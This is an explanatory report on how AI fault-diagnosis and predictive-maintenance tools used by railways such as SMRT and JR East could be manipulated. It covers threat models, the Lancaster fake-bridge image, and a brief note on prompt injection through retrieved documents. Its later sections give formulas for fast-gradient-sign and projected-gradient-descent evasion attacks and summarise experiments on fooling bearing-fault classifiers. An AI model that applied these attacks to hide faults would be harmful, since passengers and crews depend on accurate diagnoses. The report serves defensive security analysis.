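# Securing AI diagnostic and predictive-maintenance systems in rail and other transport against manipulation

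## What do AI diagnostic systems in transport do?

An AI diagnostic system is software that infers from data whether equipment is faulty, what the fault is, or what staff should do about it. Railways use such software on trains, track, signals and overhead wires, and airlines use similar software on aircraft. Some systems give a warning weeks before a part breaks. Others are used after a failure, when trains have stopped and control-room staff must work out why. Most systems only propose a diagnosis, and an engineer or controller decides what to do.

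Because people act on the tool's advice, anyone who can alter the data behind it can influence which equipment gets repaired. How much influence they have depends on how the tool works and what other safeguards the railway has.

### Condition monitoring and the point machine

Railway staff have traditionally inspected components every few months and replaced them at a set age, whatever their condition. This wastes effort on healthy parts, and a part that wears unusually fast can still fail between inspections. Condition monitoring instead continuously or repeatedly measures properties such as vibration, current or temperature to judge the condition of equipment. Predictive maintenance also forecasts failures and schedules repairs accordingly.

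One example is the point machine, the trackside motor that moves the rails at a junction to switch a train between tracks. Each move takes a few seconds, during which the current drawn by the motor follows a recognisable curve. The current jumps as the motor starts, settles to a fairly level stretch while the movable rails slide across, may rise again briefly as they press into place and the lock engages, and drops to zero when the motor switches off. In a simple direct-current motor, the turning force is roughly proportional to the current, so the curve is an indirect record of how hard the machine had to push. Dry or dirty slide plates raise the current during the level stretch. A stone caught between the rails keeps the current high after it should have dropped.

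A program can reduce each curve to a few numbers (the peak, the average over the level stretch, the duration) and compare them with healthy moves of the same machine. It is hard to choose the limit beyond which a difference counts as a fault, because cold weather stiffens grease, and a healthy machine in January can look like a slightly faulty one in July. A tight limit raises the false-alarm rate, which is the share of healthy cases that the system flags as faulty, while a loose limit lets real faults through.

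The system estimates remaining useful life, the time or use left before a component fails, by extending the trend. If h(t) is the chosen measure at time t and H is the value at which the machine counts as failed, the remaining useful life at time t is the smallest τ for which h(t + τ) ≥ H. In an invented example, the level stretch of the curve has risen steadily from 2.0 to 2.6 amperes over 30 weeks, and the machine tends to stall at 3.0. The current is rising by 0.02 amperes a week and is 0.4 amperes below the stall point, so the forecast is 20 weeks. Real wear seldom follows a straight line, so a careful forecast gives a range. It also needs examples of parts that ran to failure, which are scarce because operators replace worn parts before they break.

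Some failures can't be predicted from a trend. Albert Soh, who led the development of Jarvis, the maintenance platform of the Singapore rail operator SMRT, says electrical parts can fail suddenly without early signs of degradation. His comments appear in The Straits Times' *What it takes to engineer an ‘uneventful’ train ride for commuters* (2026), which is branded content made in partnership with SMRT.

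Operators have begun to use such data in place of some site visits. In its 2024 press release *信号システムにおける DX を推進します*, JR East reported that about 560 of its roughly 3,200 point machines in Greater Tokyo were of a newer type, with monitoring units in nearby equipment rooms. It planned a trial on 23 of these that would cut site inspections from three a year to one and replace the other two with data analysis. JR East says only that the units monitor "various data", so they may not measure motor current, the typical case used here. Each cancelled visit means one less chance for a person to look at the machine itself.

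### Signals, images and documents

Point-machine monitoring analyses sensor signals, which are series of numbers recorded over time. Trains carry similar tools. Mothership (2025), a Singapore news site, reported that SMRT had no on-board system to monitor the condition of bogie components in real time until it fitted one to a trial train. A bogie is the wheeled frame under a carriage, and failed bogie components had caused a six-day disruption on Singapore's East-West Line in 2024.

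Other models inspect images. JR East's digital strategy report (2025) describes a two-step check of overhead wires. The software first finds a component in the picture, such as one of the hangers that hold up the wire, and then classifies it as sound or loose. The company is handing this screening over from human operators to AI in stages. JR East also uses cameras on trains in passenger service to inspect rail bonds, the small conductors welded to the rail that carry the current for detecting trains. Software compares each new image with an earlier image of the same bond in good order, and an operator makes the final judgement on anything suspicious. The company also planned to monitor pantographs, the roof-mounted arms that collect power from the overhead wire, on Tokyo's Yamanote Line. According to Jiji Press' *JR East to Monitor Yamanote Line Pantographs with AI* (2026), a trial using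 trackside cameras near four stations was to start in April 2026.

Language-model assistants work on text such as manuals, fault reports and shift logs. Their first problem is that people describe the same fault in different words. One technician writes "pump noisy", another "abnormal sound from hydraulic unit", and a keyword search for either misses the other. To address this, a model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A vector search then returns the passages whose lists are closest to that of the question. *From Logs to Insights*, by the Singapore research agency A*STAR, describes Cognitive Advisor, a tool the agency built with the aircraft-maintenance firm SIAEC. A*STAR fine-tuned an existing language model by training it further on historical technical logs, so that engineers could analyse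 large volumes of unstructured entries that were hard to compare because writing styles differed.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a second step, in which a language model writes an answer from the engineer's question and the retrieved passages. JR East has already given its whole staff a document-search assistant of this kind. The answer draws on both the text used to train the model, perhaps years earlier, and the passages just retrieved. Unlike a vibration model, which processes even false readings only as numbers, a language model may treat a sentence in a retrieved document as an instruction. Prompt injection exploits this weakness.

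### One fault, from sensor to work order

Suppose a point machine at a busy junction has started to run with difficulty. The diagnosis passes through six places, and something new can enter at each.

1. At the sensor, a device on the motor's supply cable samples the current during every move. The physical state of the machine enters here. So do the calibration settings that a technician once typed in, which turn the raw signal into amperes.

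2. On the network, a unit in an equipment room adds a time and the machine's identity number to the readings and sends them on. They leave the operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, and travel to an office system or a cloud. Settings and software updates for the unit travel in the opposite direction.

3. In the database, the readings join the asset register, earlier repairs, inspection results and manuals. Many hands write to it: technicians, contractors, equipment makers, sometimes other railways. JR East, for instance, developed its platform for track data jointly with three other Tokyo operators and a track-engineering firm.

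4. In the model, old data and new data meet. The training records went in before anyone switched the system on, and tonight's curve goes in now. The developer's choices also enter here, among them the alarm limit, any ready-made model from an outside supplier and, in a language assistant, the standing instructions that tell it how to answer.

5. With the engineer, the result becomes a judgement. The screen shows "rising friction, inspect within two weeks", and the engineer adds what the software lacks, such as a memory of last month's track work. In a chatbot the engineer's own question is an input too.

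6. In the work order, the judgement becomes an instruction to a crew: this machine, this job, this night. If the software has permission to create orders itself, its output enters the maintenance system here without passing through step 5.

The crew then records what it found and did, and the record goes back into the database, where it may serve as training data or as a precedent for the next search. If the crew replaced the motor but the real cause was a loose cable that someone happened to push back into place, the database will wrongly list the motor replacement as the fix.

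### Jarvis in Singapore

Jarvis combines fault prediction and a chatbot in one platform. STRIDES Technologies, SMRT's engineering arm, developed it, and it runs on Oracle's cloud. Before Jarvis, engineers investigating the cause of a failure spent much of their time gathering material. *In Singapore, SMRT applies AI on decades of data* (Chng, 2026), an article on a technology news site, reports that SMRT's chief executive, Ngien Hoon Ping, told an Oracle event about the problem of having 38 years of records in formats ranging from graphs to images and flow charts. *Embedding Predictive Intelligence into Live Rail Engineering*, a STRIDES case study, lists the data the company merged, including maintenance history, condition-monitoring readings and data on the life of each asset. Predictive models search this data for early patterns of degradation, and engineers query it through the chatbot.

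The platform also links faults to specific locations. In Computer Weekly's *SMRT taps AI and analytics to predict rail faults* (2026), Ngien gives the example of a recurring fault that staff must trace to a particular point machine. Crews have about three hours a night on the track, and an exact location lets them go straight to the machine. A wrong location would therefore waste much of that time.

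By the summer of 2026, the first phase of Jarvis covered the North-South and East-West Lines. Global Railway Review (2026), using SMRT's own figures, reported that Jarvis had 11 analytics modules, for assets such as platform screen doors and trackside communications equipment, and had triggered more than 500 preventive inspections. Track and power systems were to be added later.

SMRT's and Oracle's descriptions of the language part of Jarvis do not quite match. SMRT's account below comes from Soh, in the sponsored Straits Times article. Oracle's comes from its press release announcing the project (Oracle, 2026).

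| | SMRT | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Rolled out in January 2026 | A pilot project in April 2026 |
| Language model | One model, "trained only on" SMRT's internal data and engineering documents | "Leading large language models", used with vector search |
| Connection | Not connected to the internet | Runs on Oracle's cloud infrastructure |

Both descriptions fit a first phase that began in January with a small group of users. Tamil Murasu's newspaper report *ரயில் தாமதத்தைக் குறைத்து தரத்தை மேம்படுத்த ‘ஏஐ’ உதவிநாடும் எஸ்எம்ஆர்டி* put the number of testers at about 50, with full use some years away.

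Neither account names the model behind Jarvis. It was probably not built from SMRT's documents alone, because a language model needs far more text to learn fluent conversation than one railway owns. More likely, Jarvis uses general models that their makers trained on huge public collections, and these models either receive SMRT's documents through a vector search or have been fine-tuned on them. Soh may have meant that the chatbot answers only from internal material. The difference matters for security because a general model is also shaped by its maker's training data, which SMRT cannot inspect.

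"Not connected to the internet" could also mean at least two things. The chatbot may be unable to fetch web pages, or there may be no route from outside to any part of the platform. The second claim is much stronger. It is harder to sustain for a cloud service, though not impossible, because Oracle also sells versions of its cloud that run inside a customer's own building. Neither company says where Jarvis physically runs or how the sensor readings get there. Even complete isolation would not close the entry points in the chain that pass through staff, contractors and suppliers.

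Chng also mentions AI agents as part of Jarvis, and Computer Weekly reports that some of the SMRT engineers on the project are coding them. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps on its own, such as querying a database. Neither article makes clear whether the agents can only look things up or can also change records and open work orders. STRIDES states that engineers remain accountable and that the recommendations are explainable and auditable, but it does not describe how an engineer would audit a recommendation.

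### The signalling-recovery tool in Tokyo

JR East and Hitachi built a tool for use after a track circuit has failed. Track circuits are electrical devices that detect whether a train is on a given section of line. Finding the cause of a failure can take a long time, because a technician may have to measure at many points along the track while a controller in a central office, who cannot see the equipment, directs the search by telephone.

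The tool's input is the timed log that the controller has always kept during such a search. JR East's *信号設備における AI を活用した輸送安定性向上に向けた取り組み* (2022), the press release that announced the system, gives an example. A signal fails at 10:15 and a technician reaches the site at 10:35. The technician measures 0.3 volts and no current at a transformer at 10:45, then 0.2 volts and 1 ampere at the rail at 10:55. From these entries the software ranks similar past cases and lists their remedies: a broken transformer in 2009 (replace the transformer), a metal fragment touching the rail in 2015 (clear the rail) and a short-circuited cable in 2020 (replace the cable). These are quite different jobs, so the order of the list matters to a controller under time pressure.

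MLIT's *鉄道信号システム故障時のAIによる復旧支援システム*, a prize citation from Japan's transport ministry, describes the system in more detail. The software learned from 17 years of track-circuit failures and takes in new ones at regular intervals. It reads the log automatically as the controller writes, displays the 100 most similar cases with keywords in yellow, and uses those cases to produce a ranked list of causes and remedies. The prizewinners compare its effect to advice from a veteran colleague, and say controllers accepted it because they did not have to change their routine.

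In its company release *JR東日本と、AIを活用した鉄道設備の復旧対応支援システムを実用化* (2022), Hitachi says that its method considers how rare an event is when judging similarity, so that it can find precedents that even experienced controllers would miss. Hitachi gives no formula, but a standard one from text search shows the idea. If n out of N records contain a feature, a match on that feature scores ln(N/n). Among 1,000 records, a match on a symptom found in 500 of them scores 0.7, and a match on one found in 5 scores 5.3. This kind of weighting helps with unusual faults, but it also lets a handful of old records decide the answer, even if those records are wrong.

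JR East has since designed a successor with another supplier, BIPROGY. According to JR East's *信号通信設備に「鉄道版生成 AI」を活用し輸送のさらなる安定性向上を実現します* (2025), the new system uses generative AI to write the log from radio calls between the controller and technicians. It uses manuals as well as past cases to provide a probable cause, a course of action and an expected recovery time. JR East planned to introduce it by March 2026 and expected it to halve recovery times in complex cases.

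The new tool changes where errors or manipulated data can enter the system. Controllers typed every line into the old tool, so they had at least read it. In the new one, a misheard voltage can pass from the radio into the diagnosis unless somebody checks the transcript. The manufacturer used to load past cases periodically, and controllers checked the manuals themselves, outside the analysis. Staff can now add both cases and manuals to the system every day, which keeps the material more current but also lets many more people change the material the model uses. In both versions, the controller looks at the result and gives the orders.

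### Advice and fail-safe control

None of these tools sets a signal or drives a train. The signalling system does that work, and railway engineers build it to be fail-safe, which means that a failure leads to a safe state, usually a stopped train. In a track circuit, for example, a weak current flows through the two rails of a section and holds a relay closed. When a train enters, its axles connect the rails and the current bypasses the relay, which opens and turns the signal behind the train red. A broken cable also cuts off the relay's current and turns the signal red. The sample log in the MLIT document begins with such an event, a track circuit that reported a fault with no train in the section. The recovery tool is used only after the fail-safe equipment has stopped the traffic.

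Newer lines do the same job by radio. JR East describes its ATACS system as train control that prevents collisions and excessive speed, and lists it separately from the AI that helps staff recover from failures. Oracle makes this distinction somewhat less clear when it writes that Jarvis works by "bridging advanced technology with safety-critical operations", although the functions it then lists are analysis, prediction and advice.

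The separation could weaken as the tools are allowed to do more. JR East plans to connect AI agents to its internal systems and have them take over some operations and maintenance work. It lists wrong information and overreliance among the risks, and its safeguards include a rule that employees make the final decision.

Signalling protects against only some of the faults that these systems diagnose. If a point machine sticks, contacts inside it fail to confirm that the rails have locked, so the signal stays red and trains are delayed. But a track circuit detects only that a train is present, not the condition of its wheels and axles. Protection against a worn bogie therefore depends on inspection, monitoring and any separate trackside detectors the railway has.

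## Who might manipulate a diagnosis, and what harm would follow?

To manipulate a diagnosis, an attacker needs a reason, access to some part of the chain from sensor to work order, and enough knowledge to make the false result believable. Security engineers call a description of these things a threat model. Writing one before choosing safeguards is useful because a well-guarded database offers no protection against a fake picture posted on social media.

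### Aim, access and knowledge

An attacker may want to hide a real fault, invent one, send engineers to the wrong place, or steal data about the network. Attackers' access ranges from none to permission to change the model. An attacker with full knowledge of the model (a white-box attack) can usually work faster than one without full knowledge (a black-box attack). Knowledge of the railway can matter just as much, such as which junction has no alternative route or how warm a healthy bearing runs in summer.

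Documented cases are few, so the comparison below rests mostly on the access and incentives that each group normally has.

| Who | Likely aim | Usual access | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| State actors | Steal network data, prepare or cause disruption | Remote intrusion, sometimes through a supplier | Can acquire a lot, given time |
| Criminals | Sell data or extort money | Office systems, stolen passwords | Good on IT, poor on railways |
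| Insiders | Hide or invent a fault | Records, settings and the equipment itself | Good on the equipment, less so on the model |
| Suppliers | Hide or invent a fault to suit a contract | Software updates, sometimes the model | Often full knowledge of the model |
| Hoaxers | Invent a fault | Public channels only | Almost none needed |

The best evidence concerns criminals. ITPro's *Hacking groups have the transport network firmly in their sights* (2026) reports that two members of the hacking group Scattered Spider pleaded guilty over an attack on Transport for London. The attack cost the organisation a reported £29 million, and it had to call in all 28,000 employees to reset their passwords. Criminals can sell stolen data but not a falsified bearing temperature, though they could still demand money to reveal which readings were false.

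A hostile state might value disruption for its own sake. ITPro cites a KPMG estimate that a week of disruption from a major attack on Britain's rail network would cost £1.8 billion. About £1.4 billion of that is lost economic output, and only £123 million is direct cost to Network Rail, the company that runs the track and signals. False diagnoses at a few junctions would not stop a whole network for a week, so they would suit a state better as a way to cause occasional disruption that looks like bad luck.

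Skill also limits what each group can do. CSET's *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, argues that modelling an industrial process with machine learning would help advanced attackers fail less often but would do little for less skilled ones. The report covers industrial systems in general, not railways specifically. AI may still help less skilled attackers with the separate task of getting into the network.

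Insiders and suppliers can manipulate a diagnosis using access they already have. A technician who skipped a measurement might enter a normal value to cover the gap, without meaning to harm anyone. A contractor paid for each repair gains when more faults are reported, and a supplier that pays a penalty for each breakdown has a reason to describe its equipment as healthy.

### Hiding a real fault

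In the earlier invented example, a point machine's motor current starts at 2.0 amperes, rises by 0.02 amperes a week and reaches the stall point of 3.0 in week 50. Suppose an attacker alters the readings to show a flat trend, but an inspector on site would notice the friction once the current passed 2.2 amperes, in week 10. A visit in any of the next 40 weeks would expose the fault. With three evenly spaced visits a year, at least two fall in that period. With one visit a year, the chance of missing that period is 12 in 52, or 23%. JR East's trial also cuts visits from three a year to one, so it relies more heavily on accurate data.

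If nobody notices, the machine eventually sticks and the signalling holds the trains. The harm is delay, which can be large. Antena 3's *Inteligența Artificială a confundat un șarpe care traversa o cale ferată* (2026) describes two cases from the British operator LNER. In January 2026 a driver reported a track problem that caused more than 10,000 minutes of delay. A week later LNER's AI video system detected a minor defect near Retford, and engineers repaired it overnight without delaying a train. The two defects may have differed in severity, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests how much disruption an attacker might cause by suppressing a single warning.

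Signalling does not detect every fault in a set of points. The point machine's contacts confirm the position of the movable rails but do not check the condition of the bolts and bars that hold them. If a fastening works loose and a rail shifts under a train after the signal has cleared, the train can derail. A loose fastening may have little effect on motor current, so the railway relies on inspectors to find it.

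Hiding a fault in a wheel bearing is more dangerous. The bearing holds the rollers on which the end of an axle turns, and as the rollers or their tracks wear, it vibrates and heats up. If an attacker keeps the reported temperature normal, the train stays in service. The bearing may then seize or the end of the axle may break, which can derail the train at full speed. Fail-safe signalling will not stop this, because it does not check bearings.

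Other barriers might prevent or limit the harm if an attacker hides a bearing fault from the on-board diagnosis. Some railways have trackside detectors that measure the heat of passing bearings, and these help if their readings travel by a different route from the on-board data. Workshop inspection helps if it comes soon enough, though a bearing can deteriorate between two visits. A lower speed reduces both the heat and the severity of a derailment, but staff impose a special speed limit only once they suspect a fault, and the manipulated diagnosis gives them no reason to suspect one.

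### Inventing a fault

A false report of friction in a point machine sends a crew to healthy equipment and uses up some of the limited time for track work at night. If the crew takes the machine apart, they may leave it in worse condition than before. A false report of a hot bearing is more disruptive, since the driver may have to stop at once and the workshop may remove a sound wheelset. Signalling can't prevent this harm, because it results from the railway's own precautions. Over time, staff may begin to take alarms less seriously, including real ones.

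A false alarm caused by an honest mistake can do little harm when someone can check it quickly. Antena 3 reports that in July 2026, LNER's track inspection system flagged a possible rail defect that turned out to be a snake crossing the line. The alarm came with a picture that clearly showed the snake, and LNER announced no disruption. By contrast, in the Lancaster case seven months earlier, the picture itself was false.

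### The Lancaster bridge picture

On the night of 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire and the southern Lake District, in north-west England. A picture that appeared to show severe damage to Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster, then spread on social media. According to Misbar's *UK Rail Disruptions After AI-Generated Image Bridge Collapse Circulates* (2025), Network Rail learned of the picture at 00:30 and immediately suspended all services over the bridge, which was intact, while engineers inspected it.

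The closure lasted about an hour and a half and delayed 32 passenger and freight services, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* (2025) reports that the line had fully reopened by 2 a.m. and that few passengers were affected, since the trains at that hour are mostly sleepers and freight. Delays still spread as far north as Scotland, according to Wilkins's *Officials Halt Dozens of Trains Due to AI Hoax*. None of these accounts gives the total delay in minutes across the 32 services. The same picture would presumably have caused far more disruption during the morning rush.

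Nobody has established who made the picture. *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), a commentary by the law firm CMS, describes its origin as unverified and AI as the suspected source. PetaPixel reported that the British Transport Police knew of the incident but were not investigating it.

In *Railways* (2025), a parliamentary answer dated 22 December, the transport minister Lord Hendy said Network Rail had handled the hoax image as it would any unverified tip, such as a phone call from the public. Some coverage instead presents Network Rail as having fallen for the hoax. Lord Hendy said staff caution or stop trains and send people to inspect, while checking the report against what drivers say, CCTV, structural monitoring systems and other data. AI and public reports can be useful, he said, but "they do not replace evidence". Asked how the government would respond to such cases and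 prevent them, he described existing practice and announced no new measures.

Hendy's account is plausible, because stopping the trains makes sense even if staff strongly doubt a picture. If a stop would prevent the whole loss from a train running onto a broken bridge, it is worth making whenever the probability that the report is true exceeds the cost of the stop divided by that loss. With invented figures of £50,000 for the stop and £50 million for the accident, the threshold is one in a thousand, so a controller who is 99% sure that the picture is fake should still stop the trains. A hoaxer therefore only has to create a doubt that staff cannot quickly settle, and a real earthquake an hour or so earlier makes that easier.

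People at Network Rail received the picture and made the decision, and no account of the incident describes a diagnostic model assessing the image. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, counts the case because an AI system helped to make the false image. Lancaster therefore shows the harm that one false report about an asset's condition can cause, but it is not evidence that a fault detector can be fooled. A false report from a manipulated model would cause much the same harm, and could cause more. The checks in Hendy's answer include structural monitoring, and an attacker who had altered those readings to match the picture would have kept the bridge closed for longer.

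Railways do not always stop trains because of such pictures. The Indian newspaper Jagran, in *AI से स्टेशन पर भर दिया पानी!*, reported that suspected AI images showed flooded track and halted trains around Bhagalpur while services were running normally. Eastern Railway was already patrolling the line day and night for the monsoon, which probably made the pictures easier to dismiss. *When a fake photo stops the trains* also raises the question of who should pay for precautionary shutdowns, inspections and refunds, but does not answer it.

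### Sending engineers to the wrong place

A diagnosis can name the right fault at the wrong location. Suppose a railway has two point machines, 14 and 41, and readings from 41 are labelled as coming from 14. The crew goes to 14, finds nothing wrong and leaves, and 41 sticks the next morning. Signalling holds the trains, so the result is again delay. If 41 has already failed, the wasted journey and second search make it take longer to restore service. The mistake could also endanger the crew, who might walk onto track still open to trains. The railway's separate rules for closing a line should prevent that, provided staff confirm their position independently of the diagnostic tool.

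A diagnosis that gives the wrong location for a worn bearing can be worse than a missing alarm. The workshop replaces a healthy wheelset, closes the work order and returns the train to service with the worn bearing still on it. Because the record shows a repair, an engineer who sees a slightly odd reading the following week may attribute it to new parts settling in. A technician might catch the error by measuring the removed bearing and finding it sound.

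### Stealing data about the network

Stealing data does not affect point machines, bearings or train services, but the data can help an attacker later. Maintenance records show which machines are weak, where a failure would block the most trains and when crews will be on site. Past readings and the alarms they produced would help an attacker build a copy of the model and practise on it, which brings a black-box attack closer to a white-box one. Alarm limits for bearings would show how much change the system tolerates. Fail-safe signalling and inspection cannot prevent the theft or this preparation, but they still limit the physical harm of a later attack.

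A recent theft in Spain shows how little an operator may know at first. Adif, which manages the country's rail infrastructure, detected unusual activity on the night of 24 September 2026. Infobae's *Renfe y Adif sufren un ciberataque que habría extraído 500 GB* (2026) reported that the intruders had apparently taken 500 gigabytes of unknown content. Renfe, the train operator whose systems connect to Adif's, said they had mainly reached names and email addresses. Adif said the attack had affected no system involved in running the railway. Investigators were considering whether the intruders had used AI to find a way in and whether a human error at Adif had helped them. The report gives no indication that maintenance data was stolen, but nobody could rule it out.

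### Has anyone attacked a diagnostic model?

No confirmed attack on a transport operator's diagnostic model appears to be on public record. *Securing the Future of Railway Systems* (Ibadah, Benavente-Peces and Pahl, 2024) lists 15 rail cyber incidents and related findings from 2003 to 2021, and none concerns such a model. Most affected office IT, ticketing or passenger services. The incident with the most direct physical effects happened in Łódź, Poland, in 2008, when a teenager broke into the tram system and derailed four tram cars, injuring twelve people. He interfered with control of the trams, so he did not need to falsify a diagnosis.

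Ibadah and colleagues call their list non-exhaustive. It leaves out incidents that involved only data theft, and its last entry predates many of the tools that railways now use. General databases of AI failures are limited by who contributes to them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of how AI companies handle reports of security flaws, drew 1,130 incidents from the AI Incident Database. That database collects submissions from journalists, users and researchers, few of whom can see inside a railway's maintenance system.

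Manipulated diagnoses are also hard to detect. Ransomware criminals reveal their attack because they want payment, but a hidden bearing fault looks like a bearing that failed without warning, and an invented one looks like an ordinary false alarm. An investigator who finds worn metal has an adequate explanation and may never compare the raw sensor data with what the model received. An operator that did find tampering might also prefer not to disclose it.

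How much the lack of public reports tells us depends on the number of attacks and how likely each was to become public. As an illustration, if each attack had a 10% chance of becoming public, independently of the others, the chance of hearing of none after n attacks would be 0.9ⁿ. That is 90% for one attack, 73% for three and 4% for thirty, so the lack of reports would be strong evidence against dozens of attacks but hardly any against one or two. If each attack had only a 1% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing of none after thirty would still be 74%.

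The lack of reported attacks may also have a less worrying explanation. Many of these tools are new, most only advise staff, and an intruder who reaches a railway's systems can usually make money faster by stealing data or locking servers. That may change as operators cut inspections and let software open work orders itself, because fewer people would then have a chance to catch a false diagnosis before it affected the railway.

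## How can altered sensor data or images fool a fault detector?

An attacker can deliberately cause errors like the one LNER's track inspection system made by accident when it mistook a snake for a rail defect. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the readings or images that go into the trained model but leaves the model itself unchanged. A poisoning attack instead corrupts the data the model learns from.

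The alteration can be small. A model that diagnoses bearing faults may take in thousands of vibration readings at once, and a tiny change to each can add up to a large change in the model's output. The attacker only has to work out whether to raise or lower each reading.

### One step in the worst direction

Take a simple detector that computes a fault score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

and raises an alarm when s is above zero. Each x is a reading, each w is a fixed weight that sets how strongly and in which direction that reading moves the score, and b is a constant. Suppose the detector uses 1,000 readings, the weights have an average absolute value of 0.01, and a faulty machine scores 0.4. The attacker lowers every reading that has a positive weight by 0.05 and raises every reading that has a negative weight by 0.05. Each change lowers the score, and together they lower it by 1,000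 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.5. The score is now −0.1, so the faulty machine passes.

Random noise of the same size, moving each reading up or down by 0.05, would mostly cancel out, and with equal-sized weights the score would typically move by only about 0.016. A detector can therefore do well in tests with random noise and still be easy to fool with deliberate changes.

A rule based on a single number does not have this weakness. In the earlier point-machine example, an attacker who wants a current of 2.6 amperes to look like a healthy 2.0 must lower the reading by the full 0.6 amperes, because there are no other readings to spread the change across.

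A neural network is not linear, but for very small changes to its input it behaves almost as if it were. The attacker can therefore calculate a slope for each reading and use the slopes in place of the weights. This gives the one-step attack that researchers call the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

Here x is the original list of readings and x′ is the altered one. The model is f, so f(x) is its diagnosis, and y is the correct diagnosis. The loss L is a number that grows as the diagnosis moves away from the correct one. The gradient ∇ₓL lists a slope for each reading, which is how fast the loss would rise if that reading increased slightly. The sign function replaces each slope with +1 or −1 (or 0 if the slope is flat), and ε is the amount by which the attacker shifts each reading. In the linear example, the loss for a faulty machine rises as the score falls, so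 the formula gives the shifts described above, with ε = 0.05.

### Several steps, and a chosen answer

The slopes of a neural network change as the readings change, so the direction that was worst at the start may not be worst after a full step. The iterated attack, projected gradient descent, takes smaller steps and recalculates the slopes each time:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y))), starting from x₀ = x

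The step number is t, and α is the size of each step, which is smaller than ε. If a reading moves more than ε from its original value, the clip function returns it to that limit. With ε = 0.05 and α = 0.01, a reading of 1.00 might rise to 1.03 and then fall when its slope reverses, but it always stays between 0.95 and 1.05.

Both formulas push the model away from the correct diagnosis without aiming for a particular wrong one. An attacker who wants a specific diagnosis, y′, replaces y with y′ and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for y′. This targeted version matters for hiding a fault because a faulty bearing stays on the train only if the model classifies it as healthy. If the model mistakes an inner-ring fault for an outer-ring fault, the workshop still removes the bearing.

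The same mathematics applies to pictures, for which researchers first developed it. Each x is then the brightness of one pixel, so an attacker can combine a million small changes in a picture with a million pixels. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, people cannot see a change of one or two, but an attacker can make such a change only by altering the image file. Without access to the file, the attacker has to change the scene in front of the camera, and the change has to work in different light and from different angles. *Exposing Vulnerabilities* (Bezyrgiannidis, Polymeropoulos and colleagues, 2025) surveys earlier work in which researchers misled classifiers with stickers on road signs. A sticker on a rail bond would presumably have to survive dirt and rain as well.

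Human review does not necessarily stop an image attack. In JR East's rail-bond check, an operator judges the pictures that the software finds suspicious. The operator could reject a false alarm caused by an altered picture, but may never see a picture altered to hide a broken bond.

### Experiments on bearings

Bearings were an early test case because good public recordings exist. Case Western Reserve University made small faults in the bearings of a laboratory motor and recorded the vibration. Those bearings are much smaller than a train's wheel bearings, and the recordings contain no noise from a moving train. Tests on them therefore show how the models can fail, but not how often they would fail on a railway.

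In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Condition-Based Maintenance Capabilities*, Habibollahi Najaf Abadi (2021) trained nine kinds of model to distinguish a healthy bearing from one with a fault in the inner ring, the outer ring or the balls. The models used twelve figures summarising each tenth of a second of the signal, such as its peak and average strength. The imagined attacker knew these twelve figures and had similar data, but did not know which kind of model the operator used, so Habibollahi Najaf Abadi trained a neural network as a stand-in, computed one-step attacks against it, and gave the altered figures to the seven best models.

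The effect varied greatly between models. The study measured it with the F1 score, which combines how many cases of each condition a model finds with how often its labels are right. A perfect model scores 1. With ε = 0.05, the score fell from 0.96 to 0.52 for quadratic discriminant analysis, a statistical method, and from 1.00 to 0.83 for a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It stayed at 0.99 for a nearest-neighbour model, which compares each new case with the most similar stored ones.

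Most of the errors were false alarms or wrong fault types. With ε = 0.03, the random forest labelled 498 of 658 healthy samples as ball faults, but labelled only 3 of 3,693 faulty samples as healthy. The attack was designed to cause any misclassification, not specifically to make faulty samples look healthy, so this result does not prove that faults are hard to hide.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, Chen and Yan (2021) did try to force particular diagnoses. They used the raw vibration signal from the same university, in samples of 2,048 readings, and assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the model. Their six neural networks were all more than 99% accurate on unaltered data. The iterated attack caused a wrong diagnosis in 92% to almost 100% of cases, depending on the network. Forcing a chosen diagnosis worked in at most 31% of cases on five of the networks and in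 96.5% on the sixth, AlexNet. They report that changing the diagnosis from one fault to another was easy, but changing it from a fault to "healthy" seldom worked, because some faulty signals look quite different from healthy ones.

Chen and Yan's alterations were also not always tiny. In the one-step attacks, the original signal had roughly 35 to 85 times as much energy as the alteration, but in the more successful iterated attacks it had only four to eight times as much. A person might not notice an alteration that large, since few people can read a vibration curve by eye, but a program that tracks the signal's total energy might.

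Chen and Yan's attacker knew everything about the model, which is unrealistic for most outsiders. *Evaluating practical adversarial robustness of fault diagnosis systems via spectrogram-aware ensemble method* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that the model sits on a well-protected server and that the attacker controls a weaker device between the sensor and the server. As in Habibollahi Najaf Abadi's Maryland experiment, the attacker builds a stand-in model and hopes that inputs that fool it will also fool the real one.

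An ordinary iterated attack often becomes too closely fitted to the stand-in model. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues also altered the spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is at each moment, making it less like that of the true condition and more like that of a different one. Real bearing faults change the spectrogram in characteristic ways, and any good diagnostic model is likely to rely on these changes. On the Case Western recordings, the method lowered accuracy by an average of 41 percentage points, compared with 22 for the ordinary iterated attack. On recordings from the team's own three-bearing test rig, the figures were 38 and 32.

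The results behind these averages vary widely. On the team's own rig, alterations built on the simplest stand-in network reduced the accuracy of the other four by only 3 to 17 points, while for some other pairs of stand-in and target, the target's accuracy fell by more than 85 points. An attacker who can't test the real model would not know which result to expect.

### Experiments on a chemical plant and aircraft engines

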